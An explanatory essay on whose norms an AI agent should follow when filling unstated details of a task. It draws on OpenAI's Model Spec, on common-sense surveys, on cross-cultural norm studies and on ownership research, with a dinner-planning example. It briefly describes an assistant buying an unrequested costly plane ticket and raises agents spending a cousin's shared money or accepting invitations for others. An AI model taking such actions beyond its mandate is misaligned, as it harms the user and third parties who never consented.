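# Whose common sense an AI agent should follow when norms about side effects differ

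## What an agent has to assume when nobody has told it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with effects outside the conversation, such as paying, booking, sending messages or deleting files. People usually describe a task in a sentence or two and leave the details to the agent. Most of these details are harmless, but some involve money, private information, or other people's time or right to decide for themselves. People disagree about what is acceptable in these matters, both between countries and within them. When an agent fills in such a detail, it relies on somebody's view of what is acceptable, even if its developer never considered whose view that was.

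An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. An affected party is anyone who is affected by the agent's action but did not instruct it. A side effect is a consequence of the agent's work that was not part of the task's aim. A default is what the agent does when no instruction settles the matter. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what is appropriate, which its members back with approval or disapproval. A developer can give an agent a default that matches no group's norm, and an agent can break a norm that its developer has never heard of.

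### A dinner abroad

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a dinner for a relative who lives in another country. The user gives a date and a guest list, and the agent can access the user's messages, contacts and payment methods. The task raises four questions that the user did not think about.

- The restaurant wants a deposit, and the agent could pay it from an account that a cousin also uses.
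- The relative has diabetes, and the agent could tell the restaurant.
- The agent could message the guests at once to confirm the time, although it is late in the evening where they live.
- One guest has not replied, and the agent could accept on that guest's behalf so that the restaurant has a final number.

The user is the principal. The cousin, the guests and the restaurant's staff are affected parties, and so is the relative, who benefits from the task but gave no instruction. The aim was a dinner. The side effects are less money in the cousin's account, a stranger's knowledge of a medical condition, a phone that buzzes at bedtime and a promise that the guest never made. There is a case for each of the four actions, and a helpful human friend might take all of them in one family and none in another.

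### Why instructions run out

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, describes a user who does not live in Japan and tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The white paper uses the case to discuss accountability, since the developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase. The case also shows the limits of instructions, since the user had not forbidden the ticket and no user could list every unwelcome way of carrying out a task.

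Users leave things unsaid partly because explaining them takes effort. Shavit and colleagues remark that nobody wants to tell a life story to get help with a cake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model has only the current interaction to go on and usually lacks information about the user's full situation and what safeguards exist elsewhere. People who write general rules for agents cannot foresee everything either. OpenAI compares its own rules to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case that will arise under it.

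An agent can ask, and often should. But questions take time, and answering them can require the user to disclose sensitive preferences. A user who has to approve many trivial steps may also start approving everything without reading. And an agent asks only about the choices it recognises as open. To see that it should ask about the cousin's account, it must already have some idea of what a cousin would mind. Even then, the answer comes from the user rather than the cousin.

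OpenAI thinks greater capability alone is not enough for a model to work out the right thing to do. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that models frequently work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A better model may predict more accurately what the cousin and the user each want, but that doesn't settle whose wish should prevail.

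### Background preferences

Shavit and colleagues propose to fill the gaps with "default common-sense background preferences", such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money." When the agent knows nothing about the particular user, they suggest that it lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. A user should usually be able to overrule a default with a specific request. Developers should also build agents that recognize when they are unsure what the user wants and ask for clarification, especially when the answer could change what they do.

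The same white paper opens with an agent that helps a user bake a chocolate cake by finding vendors, buying the ingredients and having them delivered. An agent that took the preference about money literally could never do this. The preference has to mean something closer to "spend what the task plainly calls for and no more", and what a task plainly calls for again depends on what people expect. A modest deposit for a restaurant table probably meets that standard. Choosing which account to pay from is harder, because the money in a shared account is not only the user's.

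The preference is also one that users hold. Shavit and colleagues give no example of a background preference that an affected party might hold, such as "cousins prefer to hear about it first". They do consider other people, since they want agents to refuse to carry out harm that a user intends, and a rule of least disruption could cover bystanders. They also leave open how an agent should balance two defaults that conflict, as in the dinner example, where waiting until morning avoids disturbing the guests but may lose the table.

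### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company added principles for agents on 12 September 2025, comparing an agent to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work. The version of 27 October 2025 sets out these principles in full (OpenAI, 2025). Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a rule at the highest level, "root". A user can override a "user" rule, but only explicitly. The lowest level consists of "guidelines", which context alone can override.

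The first principle for agents concerns the scope of autonomy, the agreed limits on what an agent may do, spend, access and affect without asking again. In OpenAI's version, the scope specifies which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time or money spent, data or access needed) and when the model must stop for approval. The model must stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

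OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. The user asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. Before booking anything, the model proposes a scope: three nights, non-stop flights if possible, a total budget of $4,000, the user's saved travel account for every payment, and all reservations complete within 24 hours. The list is sensible, and every item concerns the traveller's own money, time or comfort. The dinner involves more than those interests, so a user could approve a budget, a deadline and a permitted account for it and still leave three of the four questions unanswered.

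A second principle is that, within the scope, the model should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action proportionate to the objective. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and making requests that contain sensitive user data. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. The model should also favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive", which OpenAI says applies "to the user, as well as non-users". Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction.

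These protections are real but limited. OpenAI does not say what counts as disrupting a non-user, or how much disruption a user's convenience can justify. The model should also avoid a "bad surprise", but OpenAI describes this in terms of outcomes the *user* might not have intended, so the cousin's surprise at the bank statement does not clearly count.

A third instruction, headed "Assume best intentions", covers what remains uncertain. When a request is ambiguous, the model should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". OpenAI says this is to avoid unnecessary or trivial questions, so the assumption allows the model to proceed without asking. Any explicit or implied instruction from someone with the authority to give it overrides the assumption.

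OpenAI limits how far the average could be a local one. In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, localisation may never override a principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same limit but does not require it. In October 2025 the rules on scope, side effects and assumed preferences were all root rules, so ChatGPT could not set them aside to follow local custom. Local custom may still affect how a model applies them. A model could follow the same rule about disruption in two countries, yet wait until morning to write in one and write at eleven at night in the other, because it judges differently what disrupts people in each. The text allows that reading but does not require it.

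### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a default on following relevant social norms among the additions. One of the five values, care, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, so affected parties have a firmer place in the Spec than they had a year earlier.

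The rule on side effects moved the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had lowered the rule from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. He regrets the change, but reports an assessment from the AI model Opus that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. It could make a difference for the dinner, because the user can now waive the rule even though the side effects would affect the cousin and the guests. The limit on localisation still applies, since Mowshowitz found the section containing it unchanged and a user-level rule still ranks above a guideline.

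He also quotes a new OpenAI passage on predictions, under which a model may help users reflect on what they want but should not act on a forecast of their choice as though they had already chosen. OpenAI extends this rule to developers and to itself. The same presumably holds for other people, in which case an agent that is 95% sure the silent guest will come still does not have the guest's acceptance.

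### Average over whom, reasonable by whose lights

"Average" needs a population, and OpenAI's phrase supplies only "human being". That might mean everyone alive, the people who use OpenAI's products, the user's compatriots or the people among whom the action will have its effect. The choice can decide the outcome. Call the share of a stated population that would find a given action acceptable its acceptance rate, and take some invented figures for a message to dinner guests at half past ten at night. In country A, where the user lives, 80% find it acceptable. In country B, where the guests live, 30% do. If nine-tenths of the people in the average live in A, the pooled rate is

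0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

With equal weights, the share of people who would accept the message is 55%, and among the guests' compatriots alone it is 30%. An agent that acts whenever most people would accept the action sends the message in the first two cases and waits in the third, though only the weighting has changed. A company that averaged over its own customers would unintentionally give the most weight to the countries where it sells most. Even choosing the right country doesn't settle what these guests think, since on the invented figures three in ten people in B would not object. How much common sense people share is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it.

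An average describes what people do or prefer, while calling something "reasonable" judges it, so a common practice may not be a reasonable one. Perhaps most hosts would never think to tell a restaurant about a guest's diabetes, though a doctor would call it the reasonable thing to do. Perhaps most people in some place borrow from a shared account without mentioning it, though a cousin thinks the habit outrageous. Shavit and colleagues mention the professional standard of care, the actions that the law expects of a reasonable and prudent party. A court applies such a standard afterwards, in one jurisdiction, with both sides present, whereas the agent has to apply its version beforehand, possibly across a border, having heard only from the user.

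For now, OpenAI's staff have the largest say in what "reasonable" means for its models. In its account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI reports that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the result. Members of the public can send feedback, and some of it has led to changes. The company also reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. That is an encouraging sign for the method, but employees of one company are a narrow sample of people, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people in other countries would call reasonable.

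The phrase also describes the wrong person for much of what agents do, because it covers only what the model should assume about *users*. An average, reasonable user who has asked for a dinner wants it to go well, at a fair price and with few questions, and those wishes favor all four of the doubtful actions. The reasons against them have to come from what the cousin, the relative and the guests expect, which falls under the duty to limit disruption to non-users or the newer default on relevant social norms. "Relevant" then raises the same difficulty as "average", because the user's country, the relative's country and the family itself may each have a norm about shared money. OpenAI's worked examples may not help much with such a case. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new ones is that their answers are overdetermined, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them how to handle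 a difficult case.

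## How far common sense is shared

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in a 1975 essay, later a chapter of *Local Knowledge*, that common sense is a cultural system, as religion and law are. People learn it from those around them, and it differs from place to place, but it doesn't feel learned. A religious believer may defend a belief by appealing to revelation, and a scientist may appeal to method, but people defending common sense say it needs no defense because it is simply how the world is.

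Geertz borrowed an example from Edward Evans-Pritchard, an anthropologist who lived among the Azande of central Africa. A boy stubbed his foot on a tree stump, and the wound festered. The boy blamed witchcraft, Evans-Pritchard told him he had been careless, and each thought he was stating the obvious. The boy answered that he had looked where he was going, as anyone must with so many stumps about, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him.

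According to *On Common Sense*, a volume from the Institute for Philosophy and Social Theory, Geertz thought that common sense can also limit what people consider possible and morally permissible. If so, the staff who write an agent's defaults will have trouble noticing which of their assumptions are local, because those assumptions will look to them like facts.

An agent needs common sense about both the physical world and conduct. It should know that twelve people will not fit at a table for four, and have some idea whether to message a guest late in the evening. It will discover a mistake about the table fairly quickly, but only other people can correct its mistakes about conduct, and they may disagree with one another or keep their annoyance to themselves.

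### Measuring agreement

People usually define common sense as what all sensible people know. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from a computational social science laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that this is circular, because the main evidence that people are sensible is that they have common sense. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the same laboratory proposed a way out in a 2024 paper, *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They do not decide in advance who is sensible. They show people a claim and ask whether they agree with it, and whether they think most other people would. The answers yield three numbers, whose formulas Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, sets out in slides for a reading group:

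- Consensus is 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|. It is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree.
- Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer.
- Commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness).

Whiting and Watts chose the geometric mean so that a claim scores high only if people agree on it and know that others agree. If everyone believed a claim but thought they were alone in believing it, it would score 0, rather than the 0.5 that an ordinary average would give.

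In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) report that 19 of 22 people agreed with the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought that most others would. Consensus is 2 × |0.86 − 0.5| = 0.73 and awareness is 0.95, so the claim scores √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Because that majority is slim, consensus is 0.14, and the claim could not score above 0.38 even if everyone had guessed the majority's answer.

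A claim's score does not show whether the people who agree on one claim also agree on the next. For that, Whiting and Watts look for the largest fraction *p* of people who give the same answers on a fraction *q* of the claims. Take three invented cousins and three claims about a family dinner, leaving aside their predictions about other people:

| | The host may mention a guest's diabetes to the restaurant | Nobody should message after ten | Family money is for everyone |
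|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| Ben | agrees | agrees | disagrees |
| Chloe | agrees | disagrees | disagrees |

All three people give the same answer on one claim, so *p* is 1 when *q* is one third. The largest group that agrees on two claims has two members, so *p* falls to two thirds when *q* is two thirds. No two people agree on all three claims. Ben agrees with Ana on two claims and with Chloe on two, but not the same two.

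### Agreement within one country

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 short claims. Some came from databases built to teach machines common sense ("A ball is round"), and others from news articles, American campaign emails and books of aphorisms. They got about a third by asking people directly. Then 2,046 raters each judged 50 randomly chosen claims, so each claim had about 23 raters.

The median claim scored 70%, according to the appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Plain statements of fact scored highest, averaging 9.38 points more than opinions. Claims about the physical world also scored higher than claims about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Liu's slides list technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. According to CSSLab's project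 page, raters were almost perfectly calibrated about technical claims but overestimated how many others would agree with claims about religion. So people agree least, and sometimes predict each other's views worst, on subjects closer to what an agent has to know about how to behave.

The collective result showed even less agreement. Each rater had seen only 50 claims, so Whiting and Watts trained a statistical model on the 102,300 real ratings and used it to predict the rest of the nine million possible ones. They examined 50 claims from across the range of scores. About 8% of people gave the same answers on a quarter of those claims, and almost nobody did on half. Liu notes that Whiting and Watts consider even these figures too high, partly because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

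The 8% figure comes from a strict test. Two people match on a claim only if they share both an opinion and a prediction of what everyone else thinks, as CSSLab explains in an article on the work. Small disagreements also add up across claims. The median rater's score, which combines how often a person sides with the majority and how often they predict it, was 79%. If someone sides with the majority four times in five, independently each time, the chance of doing so on twelve claims in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

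The same arithmetic applies to an agent that makes several assumptions in one task. If each of the four actions in the dinner example were acceptable to 80% of people, independently of the others, only 41% (0.8^4) would accept all four. Real answers are not independent, so the true share could be higher or lower, but an agent that checks its defaults one at a time will tend to overestimate how many people would accept them all.

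Demographic information would not help the agent much here, because age, education and political leaning had little to do with how commonsensical a rater was. Raters who were better at reading other people's emotions did score higher. Old and young, or left and right, may still hold different beliefs, since the score measures how often a rater sides with the overall majority, not on which claims.

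Whiting and Watts recruited people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2022. All but ten of those recruited were in the United States, about 62% of the final sample had at least a four-year degree, and all the claims were in English. The disagreement therefore arose within one country and one language, among people who in theory share a culture. Americans disagree about ownership too. The study cannot show which beliefs people share elsewhere, and the two researchers see a global study as the logical next step, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of Watts's business school. Whiting and Watts also let raters decide who "other people" were, so each rater had to choose a population, much as a model must when OpenAI tells it to assume an "average, reasonable human being".

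### Thirty-five language models

Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models. These included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the Claude 3 models, Gemini Pro 1.0, and models with downloadable weights from the Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Falcon, Qwen2 and Flan-T5 families. The oldest dated from October 2022 and the newest, GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores are for past generations of models.

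Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of the human raters, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Models that users preferred in head-to-head comparisons did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 reached 75.7%, slightly below GPT-3.5 at 76.8%. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, reached 80.4%.

A model loses points in this ranking whenever it disagrees with the majority of some two dozen Americans, whether or not the majority is right, so the ranking doesn't measure good sense. Claude 3 Opus rejected the claim about showing up, as 43% of the human raters did, but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. An agent that handles other people's money and time mainly needs to make such predictions. GPT-5 scored 79.6% on awareness alone and GPT-3.5 scored 75.4%, so GPT-5 predicted people's opinions better even though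 it agreed with them less often.

The models did worse at reproducing how opinion divides. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, then compared each claim's score in that population with its score among the human raters. The best correlation was 0.43. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, but some of the gap from 1 is chance rather than disagreement, because each half had only about a dozen raters per claim. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were split. An agent that treated these probabilities as acceptance rates would often assume near-unanimity where a large minority objects. How well models predict the norms of a particular place is a separate question.

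### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies directly about conduct between July 2023 and May 2024. They combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, crying, flirting and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 norms. Each participant rated a random selection on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". Some also said whether the main objection to a behaviour would be that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it lacked sense.

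The rankings were very similar across societies. People generally disapproved of the same behaviours, and for the same reasons. They found kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. When the researchers split the societies into two halves by moral values, the two halves' patterns of objections correlated at between 0.88 and 0.96. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that ratings varied much more between behaviours within a society than between societies for the same behaviour.

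That finding partly reflects the choice of items, because a list that runs from shouting in a job interview to talking in a park is bound to produce wide differences between behaviours. An agent rarely needs help with these extremes. Its hard cases lie in the middle, where a modest difference between societies can decide whether an action is acceptable. The 150 norms also concern visible behaviour in public places. None involves spending a relative's money, passing on a diagnosis or accepting an invitation in someone else's name.

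Societies did differ in how permissive they were overall. Eriksson and colleagues explain this with moral foundations theory, which distinguishes "individualising" concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from "binding" concerns that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). The survey measured the balance between them with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Average scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where binding concerns weighed most, to 1.3 in Sweden. Each point towards the individualising end was associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive, or a difference of about 0.9 points between the two countries if the other variables in the statistical model are equal.

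The direction of the differences depended on the behaviour. Societies with more individualising values were especially relaxed about vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about behaviour that inconvenienced other people. For example, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema have looser norms about laughing in the park. An agent that treated a country as generally easygoing could therefore misjudge a late message, because any complaint would probably be that it was inconsiderate. Whether people consider something inconsiderate also depends heavily on the situation, whereas vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour itself.

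The explanation held after the researchers controlled for national income and for geographical and linguistic closeness, but it is still a correlation. The additional effects for particular kinds of behaviour were small, and one of them, a greater dislike of senseless behaviour in individualising societies, nearly disappeared when they controlled for how common each behaviour seemed to be. They also found signs that some of the dilemmas worked differently across societies, and they advise caution in comparing scores.

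Eriksson and colleagues build on a well-known 2011 study in which Michele Gelfand and colleagues rated 33 societies as tight or loose. A tight culture has strong norms and tolerates little deviation, while a loose one has weaker norms and tolerates more. Eriksson and colleagues consider their permissive societies to be broadly the loose ones, but their results suggest that a single rating is too coarse, because a society can be loose about swearing and tight about noise. An agent might be able to judge from a society's tightness how serious a mistake would be, but not which action would be a mistake.

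Gelfand's team had collected its ratings between 2000 and 2003, so twelve behaviours in 22 societies could be compared over twenty years. Overall, norms had become more permissive by only 0.03 points on the six-point scale, but ratings of individual behaviours changed more. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to music on headphones gained 0.48 points. Flirting lost 0.34 points and arguing lost 0.31. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but people became less tolerant of it. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of hurting others, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Two surveys are not enough to tell when the changes occurred, and the earlier one did not include mobile phone use, the behaviour closest to an agent's own.

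### From a country to a person

Even an accurate country average is weak evidence about one person. Suppose two countries' average ratings of some action differ by 0.9 points, about the gap estimated for Ethiopia and Sweden. Suppose also that ratings within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an invented but plausible figure. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the stricter country will be the more permissive one about a third of the time. An agent that knew only the guests' nationality would guess right more often than not, but not often enough to justify spending someone's money on the guess.

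The averages are also uncertain. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, an average of 54 people rated each norm in each society, and sometimes only one person did. With 54 raters and the same standard deviation, the margin of error is about 0.4 points either way, nearly half the gap in the example. The researchers recruited whoever they could reach. The participants' mean age was 27, and at least 55% were students, so the survey is a poor guide to what older people expect, such as a grandmother at a family dinner. Only 15,599 participants passed the attention check, and pass rates varied greatly between societies.

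Some of these worries have good answers. The main results held among the people who passed the check. Students and non-students barely differed in their moral values, and the societies' scores on several values matched those from representative surveys fairly well. This evidence supports the broad pattern across societies more than it supports any single cell in the table, and an agent would usually consult a single cell.

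Eriksson and colleagues do not report how much of the variation in ratings lies between countries and how much between people in the same country. They do cite earlier research in which members of a society generally agreed about which behaviours suited which situations. This can be consistent with Whiting and Watts's finding that Americans share few beliefs, because the two groups of researchers asked about different things. People can agree that nobody should sing in a job interview while disagreeing about religion or what makes a good life. The dinner's four questions probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of question, so neither result settles how far the guests would agree.

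Larger groupings of countries are riskier still. The psychologist Richard Nisbett argued in *The Geography of Thought* that people in the West tend to think analytically, picking out individual objects, while East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to the whole scene. David Lacko and colleagues tested this on almost a thousand people in 11 countries, using tasks that included spotting a single shape within a pattern and recognising a large pattern made up of small parts. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) reports that they found no clear divide between East and West. About 90 people per country is too few to rule out small differences, and spotting shapes is very different from judging whether a late message is rude. Still, the Filipino participants' results closely resembled those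 of the Slovaks, although a rule based on East and West would have put them in different groups.

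## Property and what counts as taking without leave

If an agent pays the restaurant's deposit from a shared account, whether it has taken the cousin's money depends on four things that people often confuse. Possession is current control over a thing. Ownership is a standing that other people recognise, and it normally includes the right to use, lend or give away the thing and to keep others from using it. Permission is consent that an owner gives to someone else, often for one purpose and often without saying so. A claim to a share is an entitlement that someone other than the owner may have, such as a neighbour's right to part of a hunter's catch.

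To take something without leave is to use it without the permission of a person who was entitled to refuse. An agent with the user's passwords has something like possession of the user's money, because it can move it. If the user shares a joint account with a cousin, the bank may let either of them spend the whole balance, but the agent still doesn't know whose money they consider it to be, whether the cousin has agreed to payments of this kind, or whether the family expects its members to use shared money without asking. Two people can therefore agree about every detail of a payment and still disagree about whether it was taking without leave, because they disagree about who was entitled to refuse.

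Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments*, found that judgements of ownership changed with knowledge about social norms, among other things, and did not simply follow people's moral judgements. They describe ownership as a relationship between people about resources, so an agent could not work out who owns a resource from a list of who holds what.

### Intuitions that people may share

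Ownership exists in all human societies. *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (Boyer, 2022) traces people's intuitions about it to two mental systems. One deals with competition to possess resources, which also occurs in many other species. The other deals with mutually beneficial cooperation, such as communal sharing, collective action and trade. The two systems respond to cues in the situation and together produce a definite intuition such as "this is hers". Boyer applies the model to squatters, the abolition of slavery, and whether people own their seats on the bus or their places in a queue.

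If Boyer is right, people everywhere may respond to similar cues and still disagree, because the cues can conflict and people can differ over who is cooperating with whom. Two cousins who both pay into an account could be partners in a common fund or separate savers who share a login. Boyer's model could explain either view, but an agent could not learn from it which one this family holds.

Other animals keep what they can defend, but deferring to an owner who is not defending anything is much rarer. *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues, 2020) concluded that children do this and great apes do not. *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies* (2019), by some of the same researchers, tested five- to seven-year-olds in four societies. Each child collected items from an apparatus that also held a partner's items. Most children took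 only their own items when the partner was present. Some in every society still did so when the partner was gone, but the strength of that respect varied considerably between societies. An agent's situation is closer to the one without the partner, since the cousin will not be watching when the payment goes through.

*Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared* (2024) reports on 79 children, aged seven on average, from the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Like children in Western studies, they treated a person as an object's owner if that person controlled permission to use it or owned the territory where it lay. They also distinguished between manmade and natural objects. But they did not assume that the first person they saw holding an object owned it. The study is therefore evidence that people across cultures share a core of intuitions about ownership, and that first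 possession, the cue psychologists have studied most, is an exception.

### Who had it first

First possession is the rule that a thing belongs to whoever had it first. Children in several Western countries apply it from an early age. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, showed 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, videos of two women passing an object between them. Older children relied on the rule more, and the eight- and nine-year-olds answered much as German five-year-olds did. On this evidence, Kikuyu children pick up the rule later than German children but may still come to share it.

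Working on an object can give someone a stronger claim to it than finding it first. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, told 120 children in the city of Kunming stories about two people who both want something that one of them has found. When the object was a seashell, children of every age from three to six gave it to the finder. After the other person turned the shell into a whistle, three-year-olds still favoured the finder, four-year-olds were split, and five- and six-year-olds favoured the maker. In a second study, with 283 children, merely playing with the shell did not give anyone a claim to it.

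These results depend heavily on the task. *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures* (2014) covers 176 three- and five-year-olds from seven social and economic settings, who had to decide which of two quarrelling dolls should own an object. According to Li and colleagues, who modelled their own stories on that research, the children did not use first possession in any of the study's four countries, which included China. Two teams told Chinese five-year-olds stories about a discovery and got opposite answers. When single studies in two countries disagree, the difference may therefore come from the stories used rather than the countries.

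### Game and land in Ecuador

Adults are better evidence than children about the norms an agent would meet, and using the same stories in both places avoids part of this difficulty. Espinoza (2023) reports such a comparison in *Contested Universals*. Espinoza and the anthropologist Clark Barrett interviewed 35 adults in a village of the Achuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and surveyed 1,935 American adults online.

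In each story, two men had rival claims, and participants had to choose between them. In one hunting story, a man searches all day for a wounded animal. At sunset a second man sets out, notices the animal nearby and takes it. In one land story, a man walks for days until he finds a perfect plot, puts down his machete and falls asleep. A second man comes by, doesn't notice him and decides to build a house there.

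The Americans favoured the first possessor almost regardless of the details. For game, the statistical model put the chance that an American would name him as the owner at 92%. For an Achuar participant, the chance was 63% to 66%, depending on how much effort the first possessor had made. For land, the American figure stayed above 80%, but the Achuar figure fell to about 38%, so most Achuar answers named the man who built. An agent that always applied first possession would agree with most Americans in both cases and with a modest majority of the Achuar about game, but it would disagree with most Achuar about land.

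The Achuar answers fit what ethnographers had reported. An Achuar household holds its plot while it lives on the land and looks after it, and the plot reverts to the community when the family leaves. One man explained his choice by saying that the first arrival "was there first, but he didn't build his house". Describing the land as communal in the story made no clear difference to either group's answers.

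Every land story set first arrival against building, so the comparison cannot show how the Achuar would treat a first arrival whom nobody else had displaced. The story also leaves open whether the second man finished his house first, although participants seem to have assumed he did. The Achuar participants all came from one village and heard the stories in Spanish, face to face, while the Americans read them in English on a screen. A result of 65% in a simple poll of 35 people has a wide margin of error, about 16 points either way, but the two groups differed by at least 26 points.

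In the interviews, the Achuar also tended to say that the man who had searched all day deserved credit for finding the animal, but that the other man owned the meat. An agent might treat credit and ownership as the same thing. Owning the meat also does not entitle the owner to keep it. An Achuar hunter should share widely and often gives away the best pieces. Espinoza cites other hunting peoples who go further, such as some Aboriginal groups in Australia's Western Desert, who divide an animal into a set number of pieces and give the hunter no say in who gets them.

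### Taking as a part of sharing

In some societies people get their share by asking for it, a practice anthropologists call demand sharing. Among the BaYaka, who forage in the forests of the Republic of the Congo, anyone may ask for a portion of what another person has, and the holder has a duty to give it (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026, *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*). A person there can therefore have a claim to food that somebody else owns.

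The Hadza of Tanzania also share food widely. *The "I" in egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment with 117 Hadza adults that tested whether they share because they prefer equality. Earlier experiments had usually let people give but not take. *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In private, each participant saw a photograph of themselves beside a face-down photograph of an unnamed campmate, with twelve tokens representing dried banana chips between them. The participant started with either eight tokens or four, and the campmate had the rest. The participant could then give tokens, take tokens or leave them alone.

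Participants who started ahead gave any tokens away only 40.9% of the time, and 30% of them took even more. Among those who started behind, nearly 59% took tokens, and many took more than they needed to reach an equal split. The most common choice overall was to leave the campmate nothing. The results came close to the equality of real Hadza food sharing only when participants could take from someone richer. Smith and colleagues conclude that wide sharing does not require a private preference for fairness. Other people's demands could maintain it, and so could norms that people follow because others expect them to.

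Nobody in the experiment could ask, grumble or find out who had done what, so there were no demands to observe. The results show how people divided food without that pressure, which is indirect evidence that the pressure matters in camp. They are not evidence that the Hadza are unusually selfish. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the Hadza are very egalitarian in practice and that equality takes effort and causes friction. Hadza with more experience of schooling, wage labour and Swahili culture were somewhat more willing to let others have more, so a rule that held for one generation may hold less firmly for the next.

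In a society with demand sharing, relatives may draw on each other's goods. I think the evidence suggests that this custom does not permit the deposit in an agent's case, although no one has tested this.

A BaYaka or Hadza camp member who wants food has to ask for it or take it from someone who lives in the same camp and can complain. If software silently withdraws money from a cousin's account, the cousin has no such chance to complain.

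The BaYaka share their villages with the Bandongo, who fish and farm, so an agent that knew which village it was dealing with would still need to know who was asking whom. According to Lew-Levy and colleagues, the Bandongo treat resources as the family's private property, owe shares to particular relatives such as elders and in-laws, barter with or sell to other families, and keep track of debts. Dealings between the two peoples follow a further set of rules. For example, a BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo employer receives the animal's head, tail and guts, plus a gift agreed beforehand.

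### Americans who disagree about a handover

People in the same society can disagree about property. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) showed 120 American adults a systematically varied set of simple events in which an object might pass from one owner to another. Participants judged how much each of the two characters owned the object, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2022 conference abstract. The participants agreed about some events but had sharply opposed intuitions about others.

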